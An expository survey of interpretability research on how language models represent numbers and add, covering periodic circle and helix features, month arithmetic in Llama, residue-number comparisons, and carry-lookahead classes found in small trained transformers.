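A network trained to add modulo 113 gets its modulus from the task, but a language model doing ordinary addition is given none, because 15 + 93 should give 108 without wrapping around. Remainders could still be useful, since a residue number system uses them to add ordinary numbers. Since 2024, several research groups have found that language models place numbers on circles, with decimal periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100.

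### Waves in the scores

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied a 48-layer GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned to add two numbers, each up to 260. It answered 99.7 per cent of unseen sums correctly. The researchers converted the output of each layer into scores for every possible answer from 0 to 520. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers, and the MLP in layer 45 favoured numbers that end in 8. Other components raised the scores of all numbers near 108.

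Across the test set, the scores rose and fell in waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and also in much longer waves. (At whole numbers, a wave with period 2.5 repeats every 5, so its value depends only on the remainder modulo 5.) The long waves are too flat to distinguish an answer from its neighbours. If a wave with period 520 peaks at 108, its value at 107 and 109 is still 0.99993 of the maximum, whereas a wave with period 2 that peaks at 108 is at its lowest point on both neighbours.

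To test whether the model used the waves, the researchers filtered them out. Removing the waves longer than about 10 from the MLP outputs lowered accuracy to 35.9 per cent. The wrong answers were typically off by 10, 50 or 100, so their last digit was still right. Removing the shorter waves from the attention outputs lowered accuracy to 78.4 per cent, with errors smaller than 6. Removing the shorter waves from both kinds of layer lowered accuracy to 27.1 per cent.

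The filtering is stronger evidence than the waves themselves. *Convergent Evolution* compared a transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network, trained on the same text. The LSTM's number embeddings had a stronger period-10 wave than the transformer's, but a linear probe could not read the last digit from them at all.

Zhou and colleagues also trained the same architecture on the sums alone, without pretraining on text. This model had no short-period waves and reached 94.4 per cent accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. A smaller GPT-2 trained this way reached only 54 per cent, but with number embeddings from a pretrained model it reached 100 per cent. In these experiments, the short-period waves came from pretraining on text, where numbers are mostly written in decimal.

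### Errors close in digits but far in value

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, examined the mistakes that models make. The correct answer to 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833. When Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, gets it wrong, it is more likely to answer 633 or 823, which have one wrong digit, than a closer value such as 831 or 834. On 5,000 sums of seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the model stored each number as a single quantity with a little noise, its wrong answers should instead be close in value to the correct ones.

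Comparisons gave a similar result. The researchers asked the model which of two numbers was larger when they differed in only one digit. The model was wrong 6 per cent of the time when that digit was the units, 3 per cent when it was the tens and 8 per cent when it was the hundreds. A system that compared sizes should distinguish 121 from 921 much more easily than 121 from 122.

Levy and Geva then trained probes to find a circle for each decimal digit position, with the ten possible digits 36 degrees apart. These probes recovered every digit of an unseen number 91 per cent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B. Most probes for digits in other bases scored below 20 per cent, and a probe for the whole value on one large circle succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. The Llama result is more surprising because Mistral's input has one token per digit, while Llama has a single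 token for each number up to 999, so its input doesn't separate the tens digit of 375 from the others.

These probes can't settle whether a model stores decimal digits or remainders modulo 10, 100 and 1,000. On a circle with period 100, neighbouring numbers are 3.6 degrees apart, so 40 to 49 span 32.4 degrees, which fits within the 36 degrees the probe allows for a tens digit of 4. A probe for the tens digit would therefore succeed even if the model had only a period-100 circle.

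To test whether Llama used the circles, the researchers rotated one digit's circle by half a turn while the model worked on prompts such as 375 + 0. This should shift the digit by 5, so that rotating the tens digit's circle changes the answer from 375 to 325. The model's answer matched the target exactly in only 10 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the digit, and was close in about half. An earlier method that treated number size as a straight line hit the target less than 1 per cent of the time. The circles clearly affect the answer, but rotating one at a single early layer leaves much of the information about the number unchanged.

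### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, added a straight line to the circles to represent a number's size, which the circles don't show directly. They modelled the activation for a number *a* as a combination of nine terms: *a* itself, and the sine and cosine of *a* for the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, so they call the whole shape a generalized helix. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

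The researchers replaced real activations in GPT-J with activations calculated from the fitted helix. At the best layer, inserting the real activation for the number *a* into a run with a different number raised the correct answer's score by 8.34. The helix raised it by 7.21, and the helix's circles without its line raised it by 6.83. A polynomial with as many terms as the helix raised it by only 3.09. When the researchers shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting, the fitted helix had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

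Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the model adds by rotating these circles, as in the Clock algorithm for modular addition. In GPT-J, attention heads move the helices for a and b to the last position, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and later layers convert it into an answer. In a forum post about the work, Kantamneni acknowledges that he and Tegmark could not isolate the calculation that combines the two helices, and that the results for Llama were weaker.

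Scoring candidate answers as networks do in modular addition shows how such a code would fail. Suppose a candidate's score is the sum of the cosines of its angles from the correct answer on the four circles, with equal weights. The correct answer scores 4. A candidate that is off by 1 scores −1 + 0.309 + 0.809 + 0.998 = 1.116. A candidate that is off by 10 scores 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.809 = 3.809, which makes it the closest competitor. GPT-J makes this kind of mistake. When it gives a wrong number, the answer is 10 too low 45.7 per cent of the time and 10 too high 27.9 per cent of the time.

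A candidate that is off by 100 also scores 4, so the circles alone cannot separate 8 from 108, and only the line can. The choice of 100 as the longest period is partly an assumption. The researchers chose it because the wave was strong and because people write numbers in base 10.

### Six months after August

Language models also place some words on circles. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the activations for the twelve months form a ring in calendar order, and those for the weekdays form another. Moving a month to a different place on its ring in an early layer changed the model's answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

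In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition to work out what month is six months after August. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, all before it writes its first word. A model could instead use the ring, where six months is half a turn, which leads from August to February.

The researchers first looked for where the model combines the month with the offset, the number of months to add. They used distributed alignment search, a form of patching that copies only part of an activation from one run to another. The method learns a small set of directions (here at most 16 out of 4,096) such that copying the values along them changes the answer in a predicted way. For example, copying the offset from "three days after Monday" into "one day after Friday" should change the answer from Saturday to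 Monday.

For weekdays, swapping either the starting day or the offset in this way worked about 98 per cent of the time just before the MLP in layer 18, at the last position of the prompt. Immediately after that MLP, the two could no longer be cleanly separated, but swapping the result worked 98 per cent of the time. The same change occurred at this layer for months, hours and ordinary sums. The ring of months or weekdays was present at the word "August" or "Friday", but at the last position it did not reliably appear until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model had combined its inputs.

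The researchers then copied results between tasks. When they inserted the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, whatever the original question was. Across months, weekdays and hours, such transfers produced the predicted answer at least 40 per cent of the time. For months, they worked about as often as the model answers equivalent questions correctly without intervention. Copying the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary sum made the model answer 14 or 114. More than 60 per cent of transfers from month questions to sums gave the expected sum or that sum plus 100, and none made the model name a month.

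This is strong evidence because the researchers had learned the directions for each task separately, and nothing in that procedure rewarded directions for months that would also work in a sum. The transfers also explain some of the model's mistakes on questions such as "twenty months after October", which it often answers incorrectly. When the researchers copied its internal result into a sum, the model wrote the right total (here 30) in 63 per cent of cases. In those cases it had added correctly but failed to convert the total to a month (here June).

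Weekdays fit the account less well. When the researchers copied weekday results into sums, the numbers came out 4 higher than expected, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. They say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

### Twenty-eight neurons

To see how the model represents these intermediate totals, the researchers trained a pair of probes on ordinary sums for each period from 1 to 150. The probes clearly found the totals on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. The signal was strong but less distinct at longer periods, and the researchers chose 50 and 100 partly because they suit a decimal system. The same probes found circles with the same decimal periods when applied to questions about months, weekdays and hours.

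Feucht and colleagues then searched the MLP in layer 18 for neurons whose output pointed mostly along the directions that carry the result of a sum. They found 28, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in that layer. These included almost all the neurons they found for months, weekdays and hours. They tested the 28 by setting them to zero and, separately, by setting every other neuron in the same MLP to zero.

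| Task | Normal accuracy | 28 neurons set to zero | All others in the MLP set to zero | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sums | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |

The figures for months, weekdays and hours cover offsets of up to one full cycle. Accuracy also fell sharply when the researchers removed the 28 neurons and reworded the questions. But the model also needs other layers to add. The second test left all of these intact, including those that bring the two numbers together and those that convert the total into a word. In that test, most of the accuracy lost on ordinary sums came from sums of two large numbers, so the search probably missed some neurons with long periods.

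The 28 neurons fall into six groups, one for each of the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron that responds to every fifth total also writes to the period-5 circle, and the groups write in directions at right angles to one another. For "four hours after 18:00", the six period-5 neurons each push the activation in the plane of that circle. Together, they push it roughly toward position 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5.

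Each neuron in Llama's MLPs takes two readings of its input, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies it by the other. In problems about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons take one reading mainly from the starting time and the other mainly from the offset. One of them has a high first reading when the hour is a multiple of 5 and a high second reading when the offset is 1 more than a multiple of 5. The Clock algorithm requires this kind of product. In ordinary sums, however, both readings of all 28 neurons depend on both numbers. The neurons add within each period, but the experiments don't show that they use the trigonometric identities.

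Two of the neurons respond to parity, one when the total is odd and the other when it is even, and they have opposite effects. Removing only these two shifted some of the model's probability from the correct answer to its immediate neighbours, for example from 14 to 13 and 15. The longer circles still indicate roughly where the total lies, but 13 and 15 are only 3.6 degrees from 14 on the circle with period 100, while on the parity circle they are on the opposite side.

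### How far the circles control the answer

If the model gets its answer from these circles, moving a total to a new position on all of them should change the month it outputs. The researchers tried this with each possible target month. Averaged over all the questions, the target received most of the added probability, but they had to make the circles ten times larger than normal. Even then, the results varied by question. Steering mostly succeeded on "seven months after January" and largely failed on "three months after January". Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by the interpretability company where much of the team works, describes this part of the account as "compelling, but incomplete".

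Weekday questions also suggest that the circles are not the whole code. The researchers found that the model mainly uses periods 2, 5 and 10 for these, which give only the last digit of the total. If Monday is 1, 2 is Tuesday and 12 is Friday, yet both totals occur within a single cycle and end in 2. The model answers 92 per cent of these questions correctly, so it must have some other information about the total's size, perhaps a line like the one in the helix or a faint signal from the longer periods.

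Feucht and colleagues studied one model and caution that the mechanism may not exist in others. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, give some grounds for that caution. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with Gemma 4 12B, a newer model from Google, on ordinary arithmetic. In each model they learned a set of directions that controlled the answer, then kept only the 11 most closely aligned with the circles. These 11 recovered about 84 per cent of the full set's effect in Llama, but only 23 per cent in Gemma. Steering the circles made the intended number the top answer 52 per cent of the time in Llama, but only about 5 per cent of the time in Gemma, which is near chance.

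Gemma does have a period-10 circle, and totals are visibly arranged around it in the later layers, but the circle does not by itself control the output. One possible reason for the difference from Llama is that Gemma writes one digit at a time, while Llama writes a number below 1,000 as a single token. Juan and colleagues did not test months or weekdays, so it is not yet known whether Gemma also converts August to 8.

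### Comparison with a residue number system

In a footnote, Goodfire calls the code "something like a variant of a residue number system", but without the requirement that the moduli be coprime. Its example is 17, which sits at position 1 on the period-2 circle, 2 on the period-5 circle, 7 on the period-10 circle and 17 on the period-100 circle. The comparison is partly reasonable because each circle gives a remainder, and each group of neurons adds for its own period without a carry from another, much as the channels of a residue chip do.

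Dropping the coprime requirement is a bigger change than the word "variant" suggests. Chip designers require coprime moduli so that each channel contributes information the others lack. *A Reconfigurable and Representation-Adaptive ISA-Based Architecture for Efficient DNN Acceleration* (2026) includes this requirement in its definition.

In Goodfire's example, position 17 on the period-100 circle determines the positions on the other three circles, because a number that leaves remainder 17 modulo 100 must be odd, leave remainder 2 modulo 5 and end in 7. The four periods allow 2 × 5 × 10 × 100 = 10,000 combinations of remainders, but only 100 of them can occur. The code is decimal, and it is nested because circles with longer periods contain the information on those with shorter periods. The only exception is the pair 2 and 5, which are independent and together determine the last digit.

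An engineer who wanted a residue number system with a range of 100 could use the moduli 4 and 25. The number 17 would then be (1, 17), and neither channel would have to handle numbers above 24. The periods that researchers have singled out in Llama include neither 4 nor 25. Llama's period-100 circle also has to add full two-digit numbers. For 17 + 8, it has to turn from position 17 to position 25, passing from the teens into the twenties. Adding this way avoids a separate carry from the units to the tens, but it loses the main advantage of residue hardware, which is that no channel has to be as wide as the whole number.

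Removing the parity neurons is one way to tell the two kinds of code apart. In a residue number system with moduli 2, 5 and 11, which covers 0 to 109, losing the remainder modulo 2 would make 14 indistinguishable from 69, the only other number in the range with the same remainders modulo 5 and 11. Losing any one remainder would never confuse 14 with 13 or 15. In Llama, however, removing the parity neurons does cause confusion between neighboring numbers. The short circles refine an estimate that the long circles already provide, and this overlap may also protect the number against noise.

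The two codes share one weakness. *You Only Convert Twice* (2026), a paper on using residues to multiply arrays of numbers, notes that a set of remainders identifies a number only if its range is already known. In Llama, all the periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. That may be why the model sometimes answered 114 when the researchers copied a total of 14 into a sum. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a number encoder for language models, inspired by the same line of research, that represents size with a separate term. The encoder's periods, the powers of ten from a thousandth to a trillion, are also nested.

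Goodfire's comparison came after the analysis, so it is weak evidence that hardware can predict what networks learn. Goodfire credits the discovery to earlier findings of Fourier features in language models and doesn't mention residue arithmetic as a guide. Someone who had started with a textbook on residue number systems would have been right to look for remainders and separate parallel calculations, but wrong about the moduli and therefore about what each calculation contributes. The neurons add by combining pushes around a circle, a method with no counterpart in an ordinary residue chip.

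### The expectation of arithmetic modulo 12

The prior hypothesis that Llama would add months modulo 12 failed. It came mainly from interpretability research. Small networks trained on modular addition use circles, the months lie on a circle, and Engels and colleagues had presented such questions in 2024 as natural examples of modular arithmetic. In their introduction, Feucht and colleagues call it "a natural hypothesis" that a language model would use a similar method.

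The hypothesis and ordinary addition make different predictions. A model that turned the ring of months would reach the same point for one month and thirteen months after August, since both are September. When the researchers copied these two results into sums, the model answered 9 for one and 21 for the other. Turning a ring should also be no harder when the answer falls in the next year. Llama was right on every question where the total was at most 12, such as "three months after June", but on only 55 per cent of those with a higher total, such as "three months after November".

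The ring still affects the answer, which is why the earlier experiments by Engels and colleagues seemed to support the hypothesis. If a researcher moves the activation for August to September's place on the ring, later layers can treat the month as 9 instead of 8, which changes the final answer. This shows that the model uses the ring to identify the month, but not whether it then adds by turning the ring or by converting the month to a number. Feucht and colleagues could distinguish these two methods because they looked for the total as well as the inputs.

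Another hypothesis from hardware would have predicted better. A common design for a modular adder computes the ordinary sum first and subtracts the modulus if the result is too large. To find the month six months after August, it would also compute 14 before subtracting 12 to get 2, for February. But the resemblance is only in the order of the two stages, and it too was noticed afterwards. Feucht and colleagues did not analyze how Llama gets from the total to the month, but its method is much less reliable than a subtraction circuit. Accuracy falls from 100 per cent for totals up to 12 to 68 per cent for totals from 13 to 24, and to 31 per cent for totals from 25 to 36.

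## Carry computation in transformers trained on digit-by-digit addition

Llama 3.1 8B can add 17 and 8 on one circle without a separate carry, but a transformer that writes one digit at a time needs the carry from the units of 44444 + 55556 before it can write the leading 1. In the 1950s, adder designers similarly wanted to find the carry into the leftmost column without waiting for all the columns to its right. Their solution, carry lookahead, first classifies each column by what it does to a carry.

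### Generate, propagate and kill

Engineers call the three carry states generate, propagate and kill. A decimal column whose digits add up to 8 or less kills a carry, because its total is at most 9 even with an incoming 1.

| Carry state | Sum of two decimal digits | Two binary digits | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate | 10 to 18 | 1 and 1 | Always |
| Propagate | 9 | 0 and 1 | Only if a carry comes in |
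| Kill | 0 to 8 | 0 and 0 | Never |

Nothing else about the two digits affects the columns further left. A carry is either 0 or 1, so there are only four conceivable rules for turning an incoming carry into an outgoing one: always 1, always 0, the same, or the opposite. No column can follow the last rule, because an incoming 1 can't stop a carry from going out, so only the three states remain.

Number the columns from the right, with the units as column 0. Let gᵢ be 1 if column i generates a carry, pᵢ be 1 if it propagates one, and cᵢ be the carry into column i. Then

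cᵢ₊₁ = gᵢ or (pᵢ and cᵢ)

A ripple-carry adder works through this formula one column at a time. A lookahead adder uses an expanded version, in which each carry has been replaced by its own formula until only g's and p's remain:

c₁ = g₀

c₂ = g₁ or p₁g₀

c₃ = g₂ or p₂g₁ or p₂p₁g₀

The last line means that a carry enters column 3 if column 2 generates one, if column 2 passes on one generated in column 1, or if columns 1 and 2 both pass on one generated in the units column. Since the g's and p's depend only on the digits, a circuit can compute all the carries at once. Weinberger and Smith published this method in the 1950s.

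In 44444 + 55556, the units add up to 10 and every other column adds up to 9. The leading digit of the answer is the carry out of column 4:

c₅ = g₄ or p₄g₃ or p₄p₃g₂ or p₄p₃p₂g₁ or p₄p₃p₂p₁g₀

Only the last term is 1, but that is enough to send a carry into every column above the units, so each 9 turns into a 0 and the answer is 100000. If we change the final 6 to a 5, the units column propagates a carry instead of generating one, all five terms are 0, and the answer is 99999.

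The expanded formula for c₅ has 15 symbols on its right-hand side, and the one for c₆₄ would have 2,080. Gates with many inputs are large and slow, so designers typically apply the expanded formula to groups of about four columns and then treat each group as a single column.

### Combining columns in a tree

This works because a group of columns also generates, propagates or kills a carry. To find the state of a group made of two neighbouring parts, we look at the left part first. If it generates or kills, so does the group. If it propagates, the group has the same state as the right part. With g and p for the left part and g′ and p′ for the right, the rule is

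(g, p) ∘ (g′, p′) = (g or pg′, pp′)

The rule for combining states is associative. With three neighbouring parts, we can combine the left two or the right two first and get the same result, because each state is a function that turns an incoming carry into an outgoing one, and combining two states means applying one function after the other.

Associativity allows a circuit to combine columns in a tree instead of a chain. From left to right, the states in 44444 + 55556 are P, P, P, P and G. A chain starts at the units and takes four steps to reach the left end. In its first round, a tree combines the thousands with the hundreds, which gives P, and the tens with the units, which gives G. The second round combines these results into G, and the third brings in the leftmost column, again giving G. The tree saves only one step with five columns, but with 64 columns it takes six rounds, while a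 chain takes 63 steps.

An adder needs the carry into every column, not only the last. Parallel-prefix adders use the associative rule to find all of these carries. In Kogge and Stone's 1973 design, each column combines its state with that of the column one place to the right, then with the result two places to the right, then four, and so on. For 64 columns, this takes six rounds and 321 combinations. Brent and Kung's 1982 design shares more intermediate results, so it needs only 120 combinations, but it takes nearly twice as many rounds.

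Lookahead suggests that a network should sort each pair of digits into three classes and compute the digit sums modulo 10 separately from the carries. It is a weaker guide to how the network would combine the classes, because the designs differ on this point. If each layer moved a carry by one column, a two-layer network could handle a chain of about two columns, but if each layer combined neighbouring groups in pairs, the length of chain it could handle would double with each layer. The expanded formula needs no extra layers for longer numbers, but it requires information from many columns at once. This is less of an obstacle in a transformer than on a chip, since a single attention head can draw on every earlier position.

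### Two columns of lookahead

*Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer with three attention heads, trained on five-digit sums. Quirke and Barez first listed what any correct method must do: add two digits modulo 10, detect sums of 10 or more, and detect sums of exactly 9. The last two tasks amount to finding the columns that generate a carry and those that propagate one.

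When the model was about to write a digit, its three heads attended to that digit's column and the two columns to the right. Replacing the output of the head on the digit's own column with its average raised the loss on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7. Doing the same to either other head raised it only to 0.08. The researchers propose that the rightmost of the three columns supplies one of two values (carry or no carry), the middle column one of three, and the digit's own column one of ten. The MLP would only need to store the right answer for 2 × 3 × 10 = 60 combinations, though they did not test this.

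In effect, this is the lookahead formula cut off after its second term. It includes a carry from the next column and a carry that passes through one 9, but no carry from further away. The analysis therefore implied that the model would fail when a carry had to pass through two or more 9s, and tests confirmed this. The model handled sums such as 45 + 55 = 100 well but was unreliable on sums such as 445 + 555 = 1000.

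The error rate also fits the truncated formula. In a random five-digit sum, a carry can start in any of three columns and still pass through two more. A column generates a carry with probability 0.45 and propagates one with probability 0.1, so the chance of such a chain is 3 × 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1.35 per cent. When Quirke and colleagues later trained a one-layer model of the same kind, it got 1.26 per cent of sums wrong, which is close to what the formula predicts, provided the test sums were random.

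Training the one-layer model on more sums with long carries made it learn faster but did not lower its final loss, and giving it four or five heads did not help either. The smallest change that worked was adding a second layer, with three heads in each layer. *The Lookahead Limitation*, by Baeumel, Van Genabith and Ostermann, reports a related limit in pretrained language models, finding that the ones tested look only one digit ahead.

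### Three hypotheses about the two-layer models

Quirke, Neo and Barez first published their study of the larger models as *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) and have expanded it several times since. The February 2025 version covers 44 models, and a later revision covers 46. Of the 16 models in the revision that only add, 13 got at most three sums wrong in a million, including one model for 13-digit numbers. The other three were the one-layer model, the 14-digit model, which got 199 wrong, and the 15-digit model, which got 10 wrong.

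The researchers worked out the algorithm on a five-digit model. Using ablation, they found that the model relied on 36 nodes, where a node is one attention head or MLP at one position in the text, and identified which answer digits each node affected. The leading digit was the most informative, because the model must produce it at the equals sign, right after reading the last digit of the question. Only five heads and five MLPs contributed to it.

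Their first hypothesis kept the separate yes-or-no facts of the one-layer account (whether a column carries and whether its digits add up to 9) and combined them in a list of cases much like the expanded formula for c₅. But this required too many calculations for the model to finish before it had to output the leading digit.

The second, more compact hypothesis was that the model stores each column's whole sum, from 0 to 18. It would have memorized that 6 and 7 go with 13, as it might memorize a pair of words. The stored sum would resemble the carry-save digits engineers use to postpone carries. This hypothesis also failed, because the model kept much less information about each column than its full sum.

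In the third hypothesis, the model keeps only whether the two digits add up to at most 8, exactly 9, or at least 10. These classes are kill, propagate and generate for decimal digits, though Quirke and colleagues cite no work on adders. The model also computes each digit sum modulo 10, then adds the carry.

Several kinds of evidence supported this account. The researchers examined the nodes' outputs with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. For nine combinations of node and answer digit, the outputs formed clusters that matched the three classes. The proposed procedure was also consistent with the limits that ablation had shown on which nodes affect which digits. When written as an ordinary program, the procedure added a million pairs of numbers without a mistake. This supports the procedure's correctness, but doesn't show that the network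 follows it.

Patching heads confirmed parts of the account and showed that the model repeats some work. To write the hundreds digit, the model needs the carry out of the tens column, which it has already worked out at an earlier position. It classifies the tens digits again anyway and relies on the earlier value only when the two disagree. Quirke and colleagues think this is because the model may have learned the simpler calculation first, since that is enough for about 90 per cent accuracy. Some of their models also compute a separate yes-or-no signal for sums of 10 or more, which the three classes make unnecessary.

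The later revision adds patching tests with matched controls, but only on four models, which handle six- or eight-digit numbers. The claim that the other accurate models use the same algorithm depends on an automated search for the expected parts and on ablation. The models differ in which head does each job and in how much duplication they have.

### The rule for combining classes

The three classes are well supported, but the paper is less clear about how the model combines them. The paper's equation takes the classes of two adjacent columns and gives "at least 10" if the left column is at least 10, or if the left column is 9 and the right column is at least 10. Otherwise, it gives "at most 8".

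The equation differs from the textbook rule in one case. If each column sums to 9, the pair propagates a carry, so the result should be 9, but the equation gives "at most 8", or kill. If the left column sums to 9 and the right column to at most 8, the equation correctly gives kill. A table in the same paper gives a different result from the equation in both cases, so the table must be wrong in the second.

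The equation still gives correct answers if we always start at the units. No carry enters the units column, so a 9 there can't produce one, and recording it as "at most 8" does no harm. In every later column, the input from the right is a settled carry, never an undecided 9. The paper's formula for the leading digit starts at the units, which explains how the procedure could pass a million tests.

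A tree can't use the same equation because the equation isn't associative. Suppose three columns add up to 9, 9 and 10, from left to right. If we start from the right, 9 and 10 give "at least 10", and combining this with the left column correctly gives "at least 10" again. If we start with the left two columns, the equation turns 9 and 9 into "at most 8" and loses the carry from the right. The equation therefore describes the logic of a ripple-carry adder, even though its inputs are the classes used in lookahead.

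The network probably doesn't follow the exact sequence of steps in the paper's procedure. In the procedure, a first-layer head at the equals sign uses carry information that a first-layer MLP produced at an earlier position. In a transformer, that MLP's output can't reach another position until the second layer, so the head could get the same result only by recalculating it from the digits. The head's outputs formed three clusters, as did those of two other heads that compute a combined carry in the procedure. A settled carry has only two possible values, so these heads may just classify single columns, and later components may combine the results.

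### Subtraction

Engineers can make an adder subtract with little extra hardware and no change to its carry circuit. To find 832 − 417, we replace each digit of 417 with its difference from 9, which gives 582. We then add 832 + 582 + 1 = 1415 and drop the leading 1, leaving 415. One could reasonably have guessed that a network trained on both operations would do something similar.

Quirke and colleagues trained networks to both add and subtract, starting some of them from the weights of a trained addition model. One of these started with 48 useful nodes from the addition model. After training, 42 of them still contributed to addition, and 40 contributed to subtractions with a positive answer. Heads that had computed digit sums modulo 10 now also computed digit differences, and heads that had classified columns by their carries now also classified them by their borrows.

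This is extensive reuse, but it doesn't look like the engineer's shortcut of turning subtraction into addition. The network computes the sum and the difference side by side, then selects one. The direction that represents a borrow was nearly at right angles to the one that represents a carry (a cosine of about 0.21, where 1 means the same direction). The directions for subtractions with positive and with negative answers were almost the same (about 0.9). A network that used the shortcut would have no obvious need for separate carry and borrow directions, though this result comes from a single model.

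### Nines as a special case

Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found the same classes in models with a different design. These models process the whole question at once and produce all the answer digits together, so they don't have to produce the leading digit first. Kruthoff trained them on three-digit numbers with sums below 1,000. Two-layer models reached perfect accuracy.

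In the first layer, attention brings together the two digits of each column. The main direction in the resulting activations separates sums of 10 or more from smaller ones, and after the MLP a second direction separates sums of 9 from the rest. Attention in the second layer then determines which columns receive a carry, and the last MLP adds it.

The ablations support this division of labour. With the last MLP set to zero, the models still got nearly all digits right where no carry came in. When the only carry went into the hundreds, the hundreds digit was right 14 per cent of the time and otherwise exactly 1 too low. With the most important second-layer head set to zero, the models still added 1 wherever they should, but they also added it in 42 to 69 per cent of the places where they shouldn't, with large differences between runs. In one model, removing about 86 of the last MLP's 128 neurons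 stopped the model carrying at all but left every sum without a carry correct.

Kruthoff explains the separate group for 9 by noting that two digits whose sum ends in 9 never produce a carry by themselves, since they add up to at most 18. A better reason, found in the hardware literature, is that 9 is the only sum for which the carry out of a column depends on the carry into it from the right. Kruthoff draws an analogy to an electrical circuit in an appendix and cites a digital-logic textbook, but the analogy accompanies an analysis of networks that were already trained.

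Larger models show signs of the same grouping. In Llemma 7B, an open language model trained for mathematics, Kruthoff found that activations first separate by whether a column's sum is at least 10, and in later layers by whether the column needs a carry. This evidence is suggestive, as Kruthoff says, but it comes from observing how the activations cluster, not from changing them.

### Would an engineer have guessed it?

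Someone who already knew about carry lookahead could have proposed the three classes immediately, while Quirke and colleagues needed three attempts to reach them. An engineer would also have known that the one-layer model's two columns of lookahead could not be enough, because the expanded formula has a term for every column to the right. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) starts from the way people add and arrives at similar subtasks, such as making a carry and passing it on. But its claim that a transformer needs three pairs of digits to calculate an answer digit accurately fails for the leading digit of 44444 + 55556.

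The same engineer, however, could also have proposed several other designs. The first hypothesis resembled the expanded lookahead formula, and the second resembled carry-save arithmetic. Both are sound hardware designs, but both were wrong for this model. Even the ripple-carry formula uses generate and propagate, so finding those states in a network doesn't show which adder it resembles. Anyone who asked what information a column must pass to the next would also think of them, even without a textbook. Hardware design thus supplied the right scheme along with several others, and experiments were needed to identify it.

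The best choice also depends on the order in which the network writes its answer. If it writes the units first, it needs only one carry at a time and does not have to look ahead. *Position Coupling* (2024) uses that order and gives matching digits the same position label. It proves that a one-layer transformer with two heads can then add numbers whose length grows exponentially with the size of its embeddings. The attention patterns in a trained model closely resembled those in the proof, so a prediction that every network uses lookahead to add would have been wrong here.

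### Serial, tree-shaped or neither

A simple ripple, in which carries move one column per layer, doesn't fit the two-layer models. In about 36 of every million random 13-digit sums, a carry passes through at least five consecutive columns whose digits add to 9. The 13-digit model made one mistake in a million sums, so it must handle most of these chains in two layers. A strict pairwise tree doesn't fit well either, because it needs four rounds to cover 13 columns. The network must combine more than two columns at a time, as the expanded formula does. Two levels of lookahead in groups of four, a common arrangement on chips, would cover 16 columns.

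Attention also allows a more direct method. The carry into a column depends only on the nearest column to its right that doesn't add up to 9. A head could search for that column and copy its class, skipping the 9s in between. For the leading digit of 44444 + 55556, it would attend directly to the units column. In their later revision, Quirke and colleagues show that the settled carry reaches the position where the model writes the digit, and that the last layer's MLP combines it with the digit sum. They say they have not established that any single head selects the deciding column.

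A weighted sum would work too. It would count generate as 1, propagate as 0 and kill as −1, and give the columns weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on from the left. The total is positive exactly when a carry comes out of the leftmost column, because the first column whose digits don't add up to 9 outweighs everything after it. But in a 13-digit sum, the units column has a weight of only 1/8,192, which is a drawback. In the models for 10 to 13 digits, the activations for carry and no carry are harder to tell apart. Quirke and colleagues consider this consistent with a code that gives each column a place value, but they can't identify where the carry comes from in those models.

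Evidence from other models is weaker. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) trained probes to detect carries in three-digit sums in a pretrained language model. The probes for the units, tens and hundreds all began to improve around layer 14 and were nearly perfect by layer 19. If the model used a ripple, the units carry should become readable first. But with random digits, a column's own two digits determine whether it produces a carry nine times in ten, so probes can do well before the model has combined information across columns. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) found that transformers learn to get the leading digits right first and the units last, the opposite of the order in which carries travel. A network that learns in this order could still compute its carries from right to left once trained.

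Patching could distinguish these possibilities. In a tree, some activation should hold the joint state of the thousands and hundreds columns, independently of the tens and units. A researcher could look for it by copying activations between two sums whose thousands and hundreds columns differ but have the same joint state. For example, the thousands column could kill in one sum, while in the other the thousands column propagates and the hundreds column kills. The leading digit should not change. Copying from a sum in which both columns propagate should make the leading digit depend on the tens and units. A ripple has no such activation, because its carry already includes the effect of the tens and units when it reaches the hundreds.

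## Redundant codes for postponing carries and surviving noise

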